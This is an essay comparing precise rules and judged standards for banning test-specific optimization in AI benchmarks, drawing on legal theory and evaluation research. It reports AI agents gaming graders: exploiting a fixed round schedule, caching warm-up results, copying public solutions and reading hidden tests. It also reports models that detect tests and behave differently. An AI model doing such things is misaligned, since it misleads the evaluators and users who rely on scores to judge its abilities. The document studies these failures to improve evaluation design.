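# Precise rules or judged standards for banning test-specific optimization in AI evaluations

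## What test-specific optimization is, and how rules differ from standards

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. The organizer, who runs the benchmark and writes its conditions, wants the scores to show which system is better at some task, such as recognizing what is in a photograph or proving theorems. The entrants, who submit the systems, want high scores. Work that makes a system better at the task usually raises its score too. But entrants can sometimes raise a system's score on one test without a matching gain on the task the test stands for. Work of this kind is called test-specific optimization.

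Organizers can forbid test-specific optimization by setting a precise limit, such as two submissions a week. Or they can state an aim, such as that techniques must generalize, and have someone judge each case. Lawyers have long argued over the same choice, which they describe as one between "rules" and "standards".

### How a score comes apart from the task

Benchmarks divide their data into a training set and a test set. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls this a simple trick: builders may do anything they like with the training set, and the test set ranks what they have built. During training, a program adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers to the training examples are mostly right. During tuning, people choose settings such as how large the model is, how long to search, and which strategy to try first, usually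 by trying several settings and keeping the one that scores best. Either process can make a system overfit, which means it has been fitted so closely to particular examples that it does better on those than on others of the same kind.

In an extreme case, a benchmark consists of 100 published algebra problems, and one entrant writes a program that stores the 100 answers and looks them up. It scores 100 but cannot solve a new problem, even one no harder than the rest. Another entrant's program does algebra. It solves 70 of the 100 problems and would solve about 70 of another 100 like them. The first program ranks higher on the benchmark even though it cannot do algebra.

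Few organizers would hesitate to ban a lookup table, but weaker forms of test-specific optimization are harder to judge. Suppose the second entrant makes twenty variants of the algebra program, all equally good, so that each would solve 70 percent of such problems in the long run. On any particular 100 problems, a variant's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points (the square root of 100 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the variants' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the twenty will score on average about 1.9 standard deviations above 70, or between 78 and 79. The entrant submits that one and reports an eight-point improvement that is due entirely to chance. In practice the effect is smaller, though still present, because real variants of one program share many of their mistakes and real tests are often longer than 100 problems.

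This was the worry at ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that let teams submit up to two entries a week for scoring. In June 2015 the organizers reported (ImageNet, 2015) that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, when the limit allowed about 48 submissions. They explained that a team with so many tries can pick the best of many nearly identical systems, as in the algebra example, and gain a small but possibly significant advantage. It can also use test results to choose what to research next, so that the test data influence the system's design as well as measure its performance. The organizers gave no figure for the effect of the extra submissions.

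It is unclear how much harm test-specific optimization does in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle contests in which entrants repeatedly checked their progress against a public ranking, while a separate test set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings revealed little evidence of substantial overfitting. Hardt similarly points out that the order in which ImageNet ranked models largely carried over to other datasets, even though the accuracy figures did not. Test-specific optimization may therefore be less of a concern for an organizer who cares only about the ranking than for one who publishes the score as a measure of ability.

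Neither finding settles the question for present-day contests. A second test set decided the Kaggle rankings, so entrants had little to gain from optimizing for the public one. ImageNet-era models learned from a training set that everyone could inspect. Language models, however, train on huge scrapes of the web, and Hardt observes that evaluators neither know nor control what a model has seen before the test. A worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test". One response is to keep the problems secret, and NIST, the US standards agency, has begun to offer developers voluntary tests on data that it does not release. Secrecy doesn't help an organizer whose problems are already public, and it doesn't by itself stop an entrant from learning about the test through repeated scores, as the Baidu case showed. Organizers in either situation need some form of prohibition, and they have to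 choose its wording.

### A speed limit in two forms

The law professor Russell Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses driving speed to explain the choice between rules and standards. A limit of 65 miles per hour (mph) is a rule, because a court needs to know only how fast the car was going. A law that drivers must go "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, because someone has to look at the road, the weather and the traffic and decide what speed was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, says that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas an adjudicator (the person who decides the case) gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody has done.

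Montana used the second form for its speed limit. According to the radio station KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, the state had such a law from 1955 to 1974 and returned to it in 1995, after a national limit had ended. The law set no numerical limit for ordinary daytime driving. People remember it as "reasonable and prudent", though the wording for speed was "reasonable and proper under the conditions existing at the point of operation". Drivers had to consider the traffic, their brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the grade, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead.

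In March 1996 a Montana highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph and gave him a ticket. The road was dry and almost empty, but it was also narrow and hilly, with curves and no shoulders. Two juries convicted Stanko. The Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction by four votes to three in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). The majority seems to have been most impressed that nobody could name a lawful speed. The patrolman thought 85 was too fast but offered no opinion on what would have been right. The state's Attorney General told the judges, "I cannot give you a number". One judge asked how fast a driver with a sound car could go on a clear day, on a dry road with light traffic, and be sure of obeying the law. The Attorney General answered that it ultimately depended on an officer's discretion. Montana then had about 190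 officers on the road and no guidelines for how they should decide.

The majority held that the speed clause was void for vagueness on its face under the due process clause of Montana's constitution. An ordinary driver could not tell in advance which speeds would be criminal, and the legislature had left police officers, judges and juries to decide the policy question of how fast was too fast, case by case. The statute's list of factors did not cure the vagueness because nobody had specified how much weight each factor should get.

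The Montana Supreme Court decided only that the state could not punish speed alone without telling drivers the speed at which they broke the law. It left the statutes on reckless and careless driving in place, and those are open-ended too. One day later the same judges decided another appeal by the same driver, also named *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). Officers had clocked Stanko at 117 and 121 mph coming over the crests of hills, and he was charged with driving "in willful or wanton disregard for the safety of persons or property". He again argued that the law was too vague, and lost. The judges held that a driver at 117 mph on that road could reasonably have understood that the law forbade it. Stanko also claimed that the two officers disagreed about the speed at which they would bring the charge. The judges rejected that claim. One officer had testified that speeds above 110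 mph would warrant a citation for reckless driving, and the other that speeds nearing 120 would be unreasonable.

The two decisions suggest that a vague standard causes problems near the boundary and works tolerably well far beyond it. But judges can disagree about where the boundary lies. In the 85 mph case, two of the three dissenting judges thought Stanko's speed on that road was plainly unreasonable, while the majority thought it was at least arguably reasonable. The third dissenter, Chief Justice Turnage, remarked that other drivers had apparently understood the law for forty-three years. That is a fair point about how people live with standards, but it does not show what speed those drivers thought the law allowed.

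The constitutional doctrine limits what a state may punish as a crime, so it doesn't bind the organizer of an AI contest, who can at worst disqualify an entry or bar an entrant. But someone who has spent a year building a system has much the same interest as Stanko in knowing beforehand what is forbidden.

### Between a pure rule and a pure standard

Montana's legislature adopted numerical limits the year after the ruling. The current statute, *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, in the Montana Code Annotated (2023), allows 80 mph on interstate highways outside urban areas and, on most other highways, 70 mph by day and 65 mph at night. It defines daytime as half an hour before sunrise to half an hour after sunset. A driver overtaking in a marked passing zone on a two-lane road may go 10 mph over the limit. The legislature also kept a duty to drive no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" in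 the conditions, so a driver doing 70 mph in a blizzard can still break the law.

Most real provisions are mixtures of this sort. Korobkin treats rules and standards as two ends of a scale, along which a provision can move after it is written. If judges occasionally excuse a driver who sped to get a sick friend to hospital, the 65 mph limit is still a rule, though a less pure one. If they excuse drivers often and unpredictably, the limit becomes close to a standard. Precedent moves provisions in the other direction. Suppose landlords must provide "habitable" apartments, and a court decides that an apartment without heating does not qualify. Once later courts treat that decision as settling every case of missing heat, the standard includes a rule that apartments must have heating.

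AI tests provide examples near each end of the range from rules to standards. ImageNet's weekly limit is a rule. CASC, a competition for programs that prove theorems automatically, uses a standard, and its conditions appear in *The CADE ATP System Competition*.

| | ImageNet | CASC |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | No more than two submissions per week | Techniques must be "general purpose" and likely to help on unseen problems |
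| What someone must find out | How many times the entrant submitted | How the technique works, and whether it would help on problems outside the contest |
| When the condition gets its content | Before anyone enters | When the competition panel examines a system |

Even the ImageNet condition needs some judgment. ImageNet told entrants on its test server page that "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week". The number is exact, but "you" could mean an account, a team or a company. The Baidu team apologized and did not argue the point, so nobody had to rule on it. If two groups in one firm had shared their code and submitted from separate accounts, the organizers would have had to decide whether they were one entrant or two. A ban on training with the test problems also needs judgment when an entrant trains on a translation of them, or on problems that differ from them only in the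 names and numbers.

A clear clause can also draw its line in the wrong place. It is over-inclusive when it forbids harmless conduct and under-inclusive when it allows harmful conduct. Korobkin imagines a ban on noise above 100 decibels at night. The ban is under-inclusive because a neighbour can play a stereo at 99 decibels beside someone's bedroom window and ruin the sleep it was meant to protect. A rule that every manufacturer must fit a certain safety device is over-inclusive if one product's design makes the device useless. A limit of two submissions a week has both faults. An entrant whose second file was corrupt cannot send a repaired one that week, although doing so would hurt nobody. Another entrant can send two slightly different systems every week for a year and keep the best of the 104. Standards avoid these errors only to the extent that the adjudicator decides each case correctly.

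### What lawyers compare

Much of the legal argument over rules and standards concerns evasion, the burden of compliance and the judge's discretion. Evasion matters to an organizer because entrants in a close contest will look for the equivalent of 99 decibels, and a score won that way misleads everyone who relies on the ranking. The burden of compliance falls on honest entrants, who spend time working out what the organizer permits or drop a useful technique for fear that a panel will object to it. Kaplow adds that rules generally take more work to write and standards more work to apply. Discretion matters because whoever decides what counts as "general" may decide who wins, often among entrants they know personally, and the losers must be able to accept the result.

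With a precise limit, entrants know what is allowed, but those determined to exploit the test also know how close to the limit they can go. A judged standard can cover a trick that nobody foresaw, but an honest entrant may learn only after the deadline that the panel counts some ordinary tuning as a trick. An organizer can write down the limit beforehand, leave it to someone's judgment, or do some of each, and can choose differently for each kind of conduct the test should exclude.

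## Deciding which conduct to forbid

Entrants can raise their scores by storing the answers, which almost anyone would call cheating, or by practising on problems the organizer published for practice, which nobody would. Much conduct falls between these two. Before an organizer chooses between a rule and a standard, it helps to ask how badly each kind of conduct distorts the score, whether the entrant's intent matters, and whether an outsider could see it.

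*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workable test for distortion: a score supports a claim about an ability only if a system needs that ability to get the score. The paper calls this condition protocol validity, where the protocol is everything between the task and the score, including the files a system can open and the feedback it receives. The condition does not depend on motive. In one of the paper's cases, an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary. The grader gave the empty file full marks, so the score was worthless even though nobody had cheated. Whether a score should stand therefore depends only on distortion, but penalizing the entrant usually requires some evidence of intent or carelessness.

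### Storing answers and recognizing the test

The lookup table of algebra answers is the clearest case. The equivalent for a language model is training on the test questions and their answers. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models that includes one variant, Gaperon-Garlic, whose developers deliberately mixed benchmark test questions into the last stage of training. Its scores rose less than they had expected. The variant misled nobody because they disclosed this, but entering it in a ranking without the disclosure would be fraud.

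An outsider would have trouble telling the two situations apart. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions as a final step. They then tried ten published detection methods, and almost all did about as well as guessing.

A system can also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) takes its title from the software that some carmakers installed to detect an emissions test and reduce emissions only while the test lasted. The harm is greatest when a benchmark measures behaviour rather than skill, because good behaviour during the test then predicts nothing about behaviour afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faces this problem when it tests whether models would sabotage research. *UK AISI Alignment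 Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion caused by something peculiar to the test environment. The test remains representative only in the first case, because the model would probably react the same way to that task in real use.

The developer need not have planned any of this. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* argues that training pressure alone can produce such behaviour, much as predation produces camouflage in prey. A clause against "deliberately" detecting the test would therefore miss some of the worst cases. An outsider who can run the system might catch them by removing the suspected test cue and comparing the results with and without it.

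### Fitting a program to the items or the grader

Suppose an algebra program has eight strategies, each of which solves 40 of the 100 published problems, and the time limit allows only one attempt per problem. The entrant runs all eight at home, notes which one worked on each problem, and puts these notes, which contain no answers, into the program. If the strategies succeed independently of one another, all eight fail on only 0.6⁸, or 1.7 percent, of the problems. The program therefore now solves about 98 of the 100 published problems, though it still solves 40 percent of new ones.

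A program can legitimately choose its strategy from the features of a problem, such as the number of equations, because it can do the same with a problem it has never seen. But a condition like "17 equations, 4 unknowns and a coefficient of 391" may fit only one published problem. An outsider needs the source code to find such a condition, and then has to judge how many other problems it would cover. Intent is a poor guide, since an automatic tuning program can produce these conditions without anyone asking for them.

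Shao and colleagues found a related case in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The task was to write a strong "warrior" for CoreWars, a game in which programs fight each other inside a simulated computer memory. The grader ran the warrior against each opponent in a fixed block of 100 rounds, and the warrior kept its private memory between rounds. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 recognized this schedule and wrote a warrior that alternated between two stock strategies in the early rounds, counted the wins, and used the better one for the rest of the block. The model tuned the warrior against the exact command that the grader would run.

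Shao and colleagues object that this warrior's success would not carry over to a different opponent or to a grader that wipes the memory. They are clearly right about the memory, but their point about opponents is weaker. A warrior that learns by trial which strategy works should also adapt to some unfamiliar opponents, as long as it meets them in a block of rounds. The agent broke no explicit rule. Whether it did anything wrong depends on whether learning between rounds is part of the game, which the organizer should have settled beforehand.

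Other exploits of a grader leave less room for argument. In a test that Shao and colleagues built to provoke such behaviour, the grader ran a routine three times to warm up and then timed it on the same inputs. An agent saved the results during the warm-up, so the timed run only had to look them up, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Saving results is ordinary good programming. Someone reading the code would see nothing wrong without also knowing how the grader worked, and Shao and colleagues rate loopholes of this type among the hardest to detect. (The ratings are their own judgments, not measurements.)

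They sort the failures by where the shortcut enters:

| Source of the shortcut | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer source: the solution is public | An agent asked to repair some software found the official repair online and copied it |
| Hidden state: the agent can read files or settings meant to stay hidden | An agent found the official solution and the hidden tests on the machine it was working on |
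| Generation mechanism: the test data follow a predictable pattern | A data generator listed causes before effects, so an agent could read causal direction from the order; its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639 |
| Interaction feedback: the grader's replies reveal the answers | Over more than 400 submissions, error reports let an agent reconstruct the hidden targets |
| Evaluation pipeline: the scoring has a gap | The CoreWars schedule, the reused warm-up inputs, the full marks for an empty file |

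Picking the best of many submissions should be grouped with interaction feedback. *BAITBENCH* (2026) likewise treats repeated queries to the grader separately from overlap in the data.

Shao and colleagues had a language model examine records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks for shortcuts. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, it flagged 331 of 494 passing attempts, or 67 percent, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and transcribed its solution. When they checked 53 of these runs by hand, the model had flagged 29 of the 38 transcriptions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 honest derivations. It also flagged 24 of 36 tasks in AutoLab, but that isn't a rate of cheating, because it includes tasks where a shortcut existed and the agent did the work honestly. For most other benchmarks the share was far lower, and for five it was zero. In five cases where they could compare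 scores with and without the shortcut, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those cases were selected, so the average effect may be much smaller.

### Test items in the training data

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repair problems taken from public projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision, neither of which is an accusation of misconduct.

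Many tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Often the tests required a detail, such as a particular function name, that the problem statement did not mention.

The second is exposure during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which named a parameter that the tests required but the problem statement didn't mention. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. Each of the three models could reproduce the original human fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks. The questioning model had the official solution and could have leaked it, so OpenAI used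 a further model to check that it hadn't revealed too much.

The two faults make each other worse. By OpenAI's figures, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, have serious flaws. If none of these can be solved from the description alone, a model that had never seen them before could score at most about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. Further gains would then come increasingly from models remembering details that the descriptions left out.

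OpenAI did not claim that any developer had intended this. The test problems came from public code, which many developers train on. A ban on any exposure to test items would have disqualified every model that OpenAI examined, including its own. OpenAI first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026 after estimating that about 30 percent of the new tasks were broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because it also exposed solutions, which some models copied from the projects' histories.

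Even a careful developer can miss overlap of this sort. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They found at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, copied word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. They also looked for reworded duplicates, meaning training problems that teach a model all it needs to solve a particular test problem. They found at least one for 76 percent of the problems in one programming benchmark and for every problem in another. No single published filtering method removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

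To measure the effect, they added reworded duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, to the training data at a rate they estimated to be realistic. Scores on the other half were 10 to 11 points higher than after training without them. Scores on a related benchmark mostly did not improve, which suggests that the models had learned the style of MuSR more than how to reason. This is weak evidence, because the related benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance.

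Outsiders could do this work only because the Olmo team published its data. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated. An organizer who punished every disclosed overlap would mainly teach developers to disclose less.

### Training on the type of task

A developer can remove every test question from the training data and still prepare a model for the test. It can add thousands of other multiple-choice questions, rewrite ordinary text as questions and answers, or keep whichever mixture of data gives the best benchmark results. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls all of this training on the test task. The paper does not consider it malpractice, since developers are supposed to close the gap between predicting the next word, which is how language models learn,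 and answering questions, which is what people want from them. But developers train on the test task to different degrees, so a comparison of two models mixes up how capable they are with how well they were prepared for the test.

The evidence comes from 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The tests were MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, which sets school mathematics problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such preparation at about that time, and fitted this equation:

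A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, C the computation spent on training it, c the level of computation at which models begin to beat chance, r the accuracy of random guessing and ε noise. The slope α is the rate at which accuracy improves with extra computation. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage in accuracy at equal computation. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

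They then gave all 56 models the same extra training on the type of task in each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, θ was half a point on each test and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models had improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, as expected if the newer ones had already been trained for this type of task.

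Memorized test questions cannot easily explain the newer models' lead, because the lead depended on the question format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which are usually scored by which answer a model finds most probable as a continuation. The newer models had no significant lead under that scoring, but they led by 11 or 12 points when the same questions appeared as multiple-choice items with all the options listed. The researchers also trained copies of the older models on the task and reproduced a gap of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Giving both groups further training removed the gap.

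They propose giving every model the same preparation before the test, as they did in their experiment. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. They write that banning training on the test task "may be a fool's errand" because nobody can reliably detect what a model has trained on.

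That last step is more an assumption of the paper than a result, and it may not hold in a small contest where entrants must hand over their training data. The remedy also doesn't suit someone who will use the model as it comes. It measures what a model could do after preparation, but that user benefits from the developer's preparation and so wants the unadjusted score. Not everyone agrees that the practice is innocent, either. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts training on questions from the same source as the test, such as the other half of the same benchmark, as contamination. The disagreement is largely about what the test is meant to measure. If MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, skill at multiple choice is irrelevant, but that skill is part of the task when the product is an exam tutor.

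The models in the 2024 study are now old, but the remedy has also worked on a wider set. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 when two rankings order every pair of models oppositely to 1 when they order every pair the same way. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on roughly three in four pairs of models before the equal preparation and nearly nine in ten after it. However, the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and the method needs practice data, which many benchmarks lack, and permission to retrain the model, which some commercial developers do not readily give.

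Ordinary tuning on public practice problems raises none of these doubts if the organizer has designed the problems well. Entrants are supposed to practise and have no reason to hide it. *GDPevo* (2026), for example, describes a benchmark with 24 groups of business tasks, each with five for practice and five held back for the test. The rules of the business are scattered across the practice tasks and recombined in the test, so an agent gains by learning the rules rather than by copying a solution. If the practice tasks gave away the whole test procedure, higher scores might reflect only the reuse of a template, but that would be the organizer's mistake.

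### Forbid, require disclosure or allow

Outsiders can't easily detect either storing answers or training on the test task, but the two call for different treatment. Honest entrants lose nothing if storing answers is banned, and the ban lets the organizer act if evidence turns up. If training for the task were banned, honest entrants would have to give up useful work while others continued it undetected.

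| Conduct | Decision |
|---|---|
| Storing answers | Forbid |
| Recognizing the test and behaving differently | Forbid, whether or not anyone intended it |
| Choosing strategies item by item | Forbid if the choice depends on which item it is; allow if it depends on features that new problems share |
| Exploiting a fixed feature of the grader | Forbid, and repair the grader; if the conditions were silent, cancel the score without a penalty |
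| Training on material that happens to contain test items | Require disclosure of the checks and any overlap; forbid deliberate inclusion |
| Training on the type of task | Allow with disclosure, and give every model the same preparation where possible |
| Tuning on public practice problems | Allow, and say so in the conditions |

Disclosure can be quite specific. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings, and lists which texts were compared. An organizer could ask every entrant for the same detail and use the answers to put results in separate classes or to decide which systems to test on fresh items. The organizer would still have to trust entrants who keep their training data private.

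## Comparing what a rule and a standard cost

To forbid something, the organizer has to write the clause, entrants have to find out whether their methods comply, and someone has to check the entries. Kaplow compares rules and standards by how much work each step takes and how each form changes what people do.

### Writing, following and applying

A rule usually takes more work to write because its author has to investigate before anyone acts. To set a weekly limit on submissions, an organizer should find out how many an honest team needs and how much a team could gain from extra ones. An organizer who bans "excessive" submissions can put this work off until a case comes up, and may never have to do it.

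To decide how to act, entrants under the weekly limit look up a number. Under the ban on excess, they have to predict what a panel will think, which takes longer, and some won't bother. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, and this usually favours rules. The benefit disappears if nobody reads the conditions, because an entrant who alters last year's winning program without opening the rulebook will behave the same way under either form.

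A standard also takes more work to apply, because the panel has to investigate each case, whereas whoever writes a rule does most of that work in advance. The organizer writes the rule or standard only once, but entrants and judges have to apply it to every entry, so rules suit conduct that comes up often. They also suit similar cases. If all entrants send predictions for the same images to the same server, one investigation into submission limits covers everybody. But if each entrant brings a different way of proving theorems, the organizer might have to study many techniques that nobody ends up using in order to write a rule.

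*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) provides some evidence for the point about frequency. Of four US agencies whose penalties Diver had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration handled the most cases and had the clearest penalty standard. This fits Kaplow's argument, though four agencies are too few to prove much.

The following figures, for an invented contest, show how the costs add up.

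| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the clause | 200 hours | 20 hours |
| Entrant's time per entry | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Organizer's time per entry | 0.5 hours | 3 hours |

With n entries, the rule takes 200 + 1.5n hours and the standard takes 20 + 7n, so they take equal time at about 33 entries (180 ÷ 5.5). The standard takes less time for 20 entries (160 hours, against 230 for the rule) but much more for 2,000 (14,020 hours against 3,200), so it looks impractical for a contest with very many entries, such as OpenAI's Parameter Golf.

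The panel can narrow the gap by publishing its decisions. Suppose the first 20 entries take 7 hours each and later ones take 3, because entrants and judges can look up similar cases. The standard's total for 2,000 entries then falls to 6,100 hours. That is still nearly twice the rule's total, even though the published decisions now provide much of the guidance a rule would.

### Wrong decisions and amendments

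These totals are calculated as if every decision were correct. Diver uses a wider list of costs, loosely based on the one in Ehrlich and Posner (1974), *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*. It includes the harm done by over- and under-inclusive provisions and the cost of amending them. According to Diver, precise wording can replace a judge's mistakes in applying a provision with the drafter's mistakes in specifying it.

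Suppose that in the invented contest the rule gives the wrong answer for 10 percent of entries and the panel for 4 percent. Each error takes up 20 hours, counting appeals, wasted work and the trouble caused by a misleading ranking. Errors then add 2 hours per entry under the rule and 0.8 under the standard, and the break-even point rises from 33 entries to about 42.

Entrants also find new tricks, some of which obey a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Tax lawyers call this creative compliance. If the organizer has to amend the rule three times and each amendment takes 40 hours, the totals are as follows.

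| Entries | Writing, following and applying: rule / standard | With errors: rule / standard | With errors and three amendments: rule / standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 230 / 160 | 270 / 176 | 390 / 176 |
| 60 | 290 / 440 | 410 / 488 | 530 / 488 |
| 2,000 | 3,200 / 14,020 | 7,200 / 15,620 | 7,320 / 15,620 |

With 60 entries, the rule takes fewer total hours than the standard until the organizer has to amend it twice. With 2,000 entries, three amendments hardly matter, but the standard could take fewer hours at any number of entries if each error counted for more hours or entrants kept finding new tricks. The rule takes 5.5 fewer hours per entry to follow and apply but leads to six more errors per hundred entries, so its saving disappears once each error counts for more than about 92 hours. If each error counts for 20 hours, the rule loses its advantage when entrants find a new trick more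 often than about once in nine entries.

All of this assumes that the panel produces fewer errors than the rule. If judges are inconsistent and get 15 percent of entries wrong, the rule becomes cheaper at 28 entries, before any amendments.

### Simplicity is a separate choice

Diver compares three ways of deciding when airline pilots must retire. The first, based on a real American regulation, bars anyone from flying after their sixtieth birthday. The second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

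Diver judges such provisions on three qualities. A provision is transparent if its words have a settled meaning for the people who must use it, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. The birthday rule is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many fit pilots and may let some unfit ones fly. The tables might separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite well, but they take a lot of work to use. "Unreasonable risk" is short and close to the policymaker's aim, but people will disagree about what it means. It may be no easier to use than the tables, because a conscientious judge would have to consider most of the same measurements.

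The birthday rule and the tables are both rules, because their author settled the content beforehand. They differ only in how much detail they contain. Kaplow insists on keeping these two questions apart, and an encyclopedia entry, Kaplow (1997), *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives precision its own part, separate from the choice between rules and standards. A contest could use any of the four combinations:

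| | One factor | Many factors |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | No more than two submissions a week | A table of weekly limits by team size, model size and length of contest |
| Standard | No excessive submissions, with the panel considering only their number | Techniques must generalize, with the panel considering everything it knows about the system |

People who complain that rules are crude are often comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. An organizer can make a crude rule more accurate by adding detail, but a detailed rule takes longer to write and apply. In the invented contest, suppose another 100 hours of drafting cut the rule's error rate from 10 to 5 percent, but the longer text adds half an hour to each entry. Including errors, the detailed rule takes 300 + 3n hours for n entries, against 200 + 3.5n for the simple one, so the extra drafting saves time overall only above 200 entries.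 Diver also warns that too much detail can reduce compliance, because people have trouble finding the provision that applies to them.

Exceptions are another way to soften a simple rule, but Diver is sceptical of them. An airline regulator could exempt pilots over sixty who are "reasonably healthy", which is vague, or who can "press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes", which has little to do with flying. If many pilots apply for exemptions, the regulator will also spend much of the effort that the age limit was meant to save.

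Reaching agreement also takes time. Diver expects committees to prefer vague formulas, because members who disagree about where to draw a line can still agree to ban what is unreasonable. An organizing committee might adopt "techniques must generalize" for that reason alone, and the panel would then have to have the argument the committee avoided.

Few organizers will know their own figures for such a calculation, but Diver suggests estimating them by giving a draft clause and some hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who will have to use the clause. The time they take measures accessibility, their agreement with each other measures transparency, and their agreement with the drafter's own answers measures congruence. Diver calls these measures expensive proxies, but they need not be expensive for a contest. Half a dozen volunteers checking ten made-up entries would at least show whether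 an entry takes one hour to check or five.

### Why a vague line can fail in both directions

So far the example has ignored people who cheat on purpose. Suppose a trick gains an entrant 10, in prize money or whatever else the entrant values, and the organizer catches one user in five. A caught entrant loses the gain and receives a penalty P. The trick's average gain is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × P, so P must exceed 40 to make cheating a loss on average. If caught entrants keep the gain, for instance because the publicity has already brought them customers, P must exceed 50. If they lose the gain but the organizer catches only one in ten, P must exceed 90.

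The same penalty can deter honest entrants when the line is vague. Suppose an entrant has a sound technique, also worth 10, and describes it openly, but the panel wrongly rejects such techniques as tricks three times in ten. With a penalty of 40, the entrant can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40, or −5, from using the technique, so the entrant drops it. Meanwhile, cheats can dispute the vague wording, and the panel now punishes only 15 percent of them. They can expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40, or +2.5, so they carry on. Raising the penalty to 60 would stop them, but it would increase the honest entrant's expected loss from 5 to 11.

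Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, analyse a more general case. Let x measure how far someone takes an activity, such as tuning a system to the published problems. More of it benefits the person who does it but costs everyone else L(x). At x*, the best level for everyone taken together, a little more would cost others exactly as much as it gained. Nobody knows beforehand where a court will draw the line. F(x) is the chance that the court will find x over the line, in which case the person pays L(x). The incentive to go a little beyond x* is then

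[1 − F(x*)] · L′(x*) − F′(x*) · L(x*)

Here L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm to others and the chance of punishment rise with x. The part before the minus sign reflects the chance of escaping punishment, which encourages people to go too far. The part after it reflects how much they can reduce their risk by holding back. People exceed x* if the whole expression is positive and stop short of it if the expression is negative.

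Suppose x* is 10, the cost to others is proportional to x, and the court's line follows a bell curve centred on 10. The court is then too strict as often as it is too lenient. Dividing the expression by the constant rate L′ gives 0.5 − 10 × F′(10). If the line is slightly vague, with a standard deviation of 2, this comes to about −1.5, and people do less than they should. If the line is very vague, with a standard deviation of 10, it comes to about +0.1, and people do slightly more than they should. The effects of the court's mistakes on behaviour therefore don't cancel out, even though the mistakes are unbiased.

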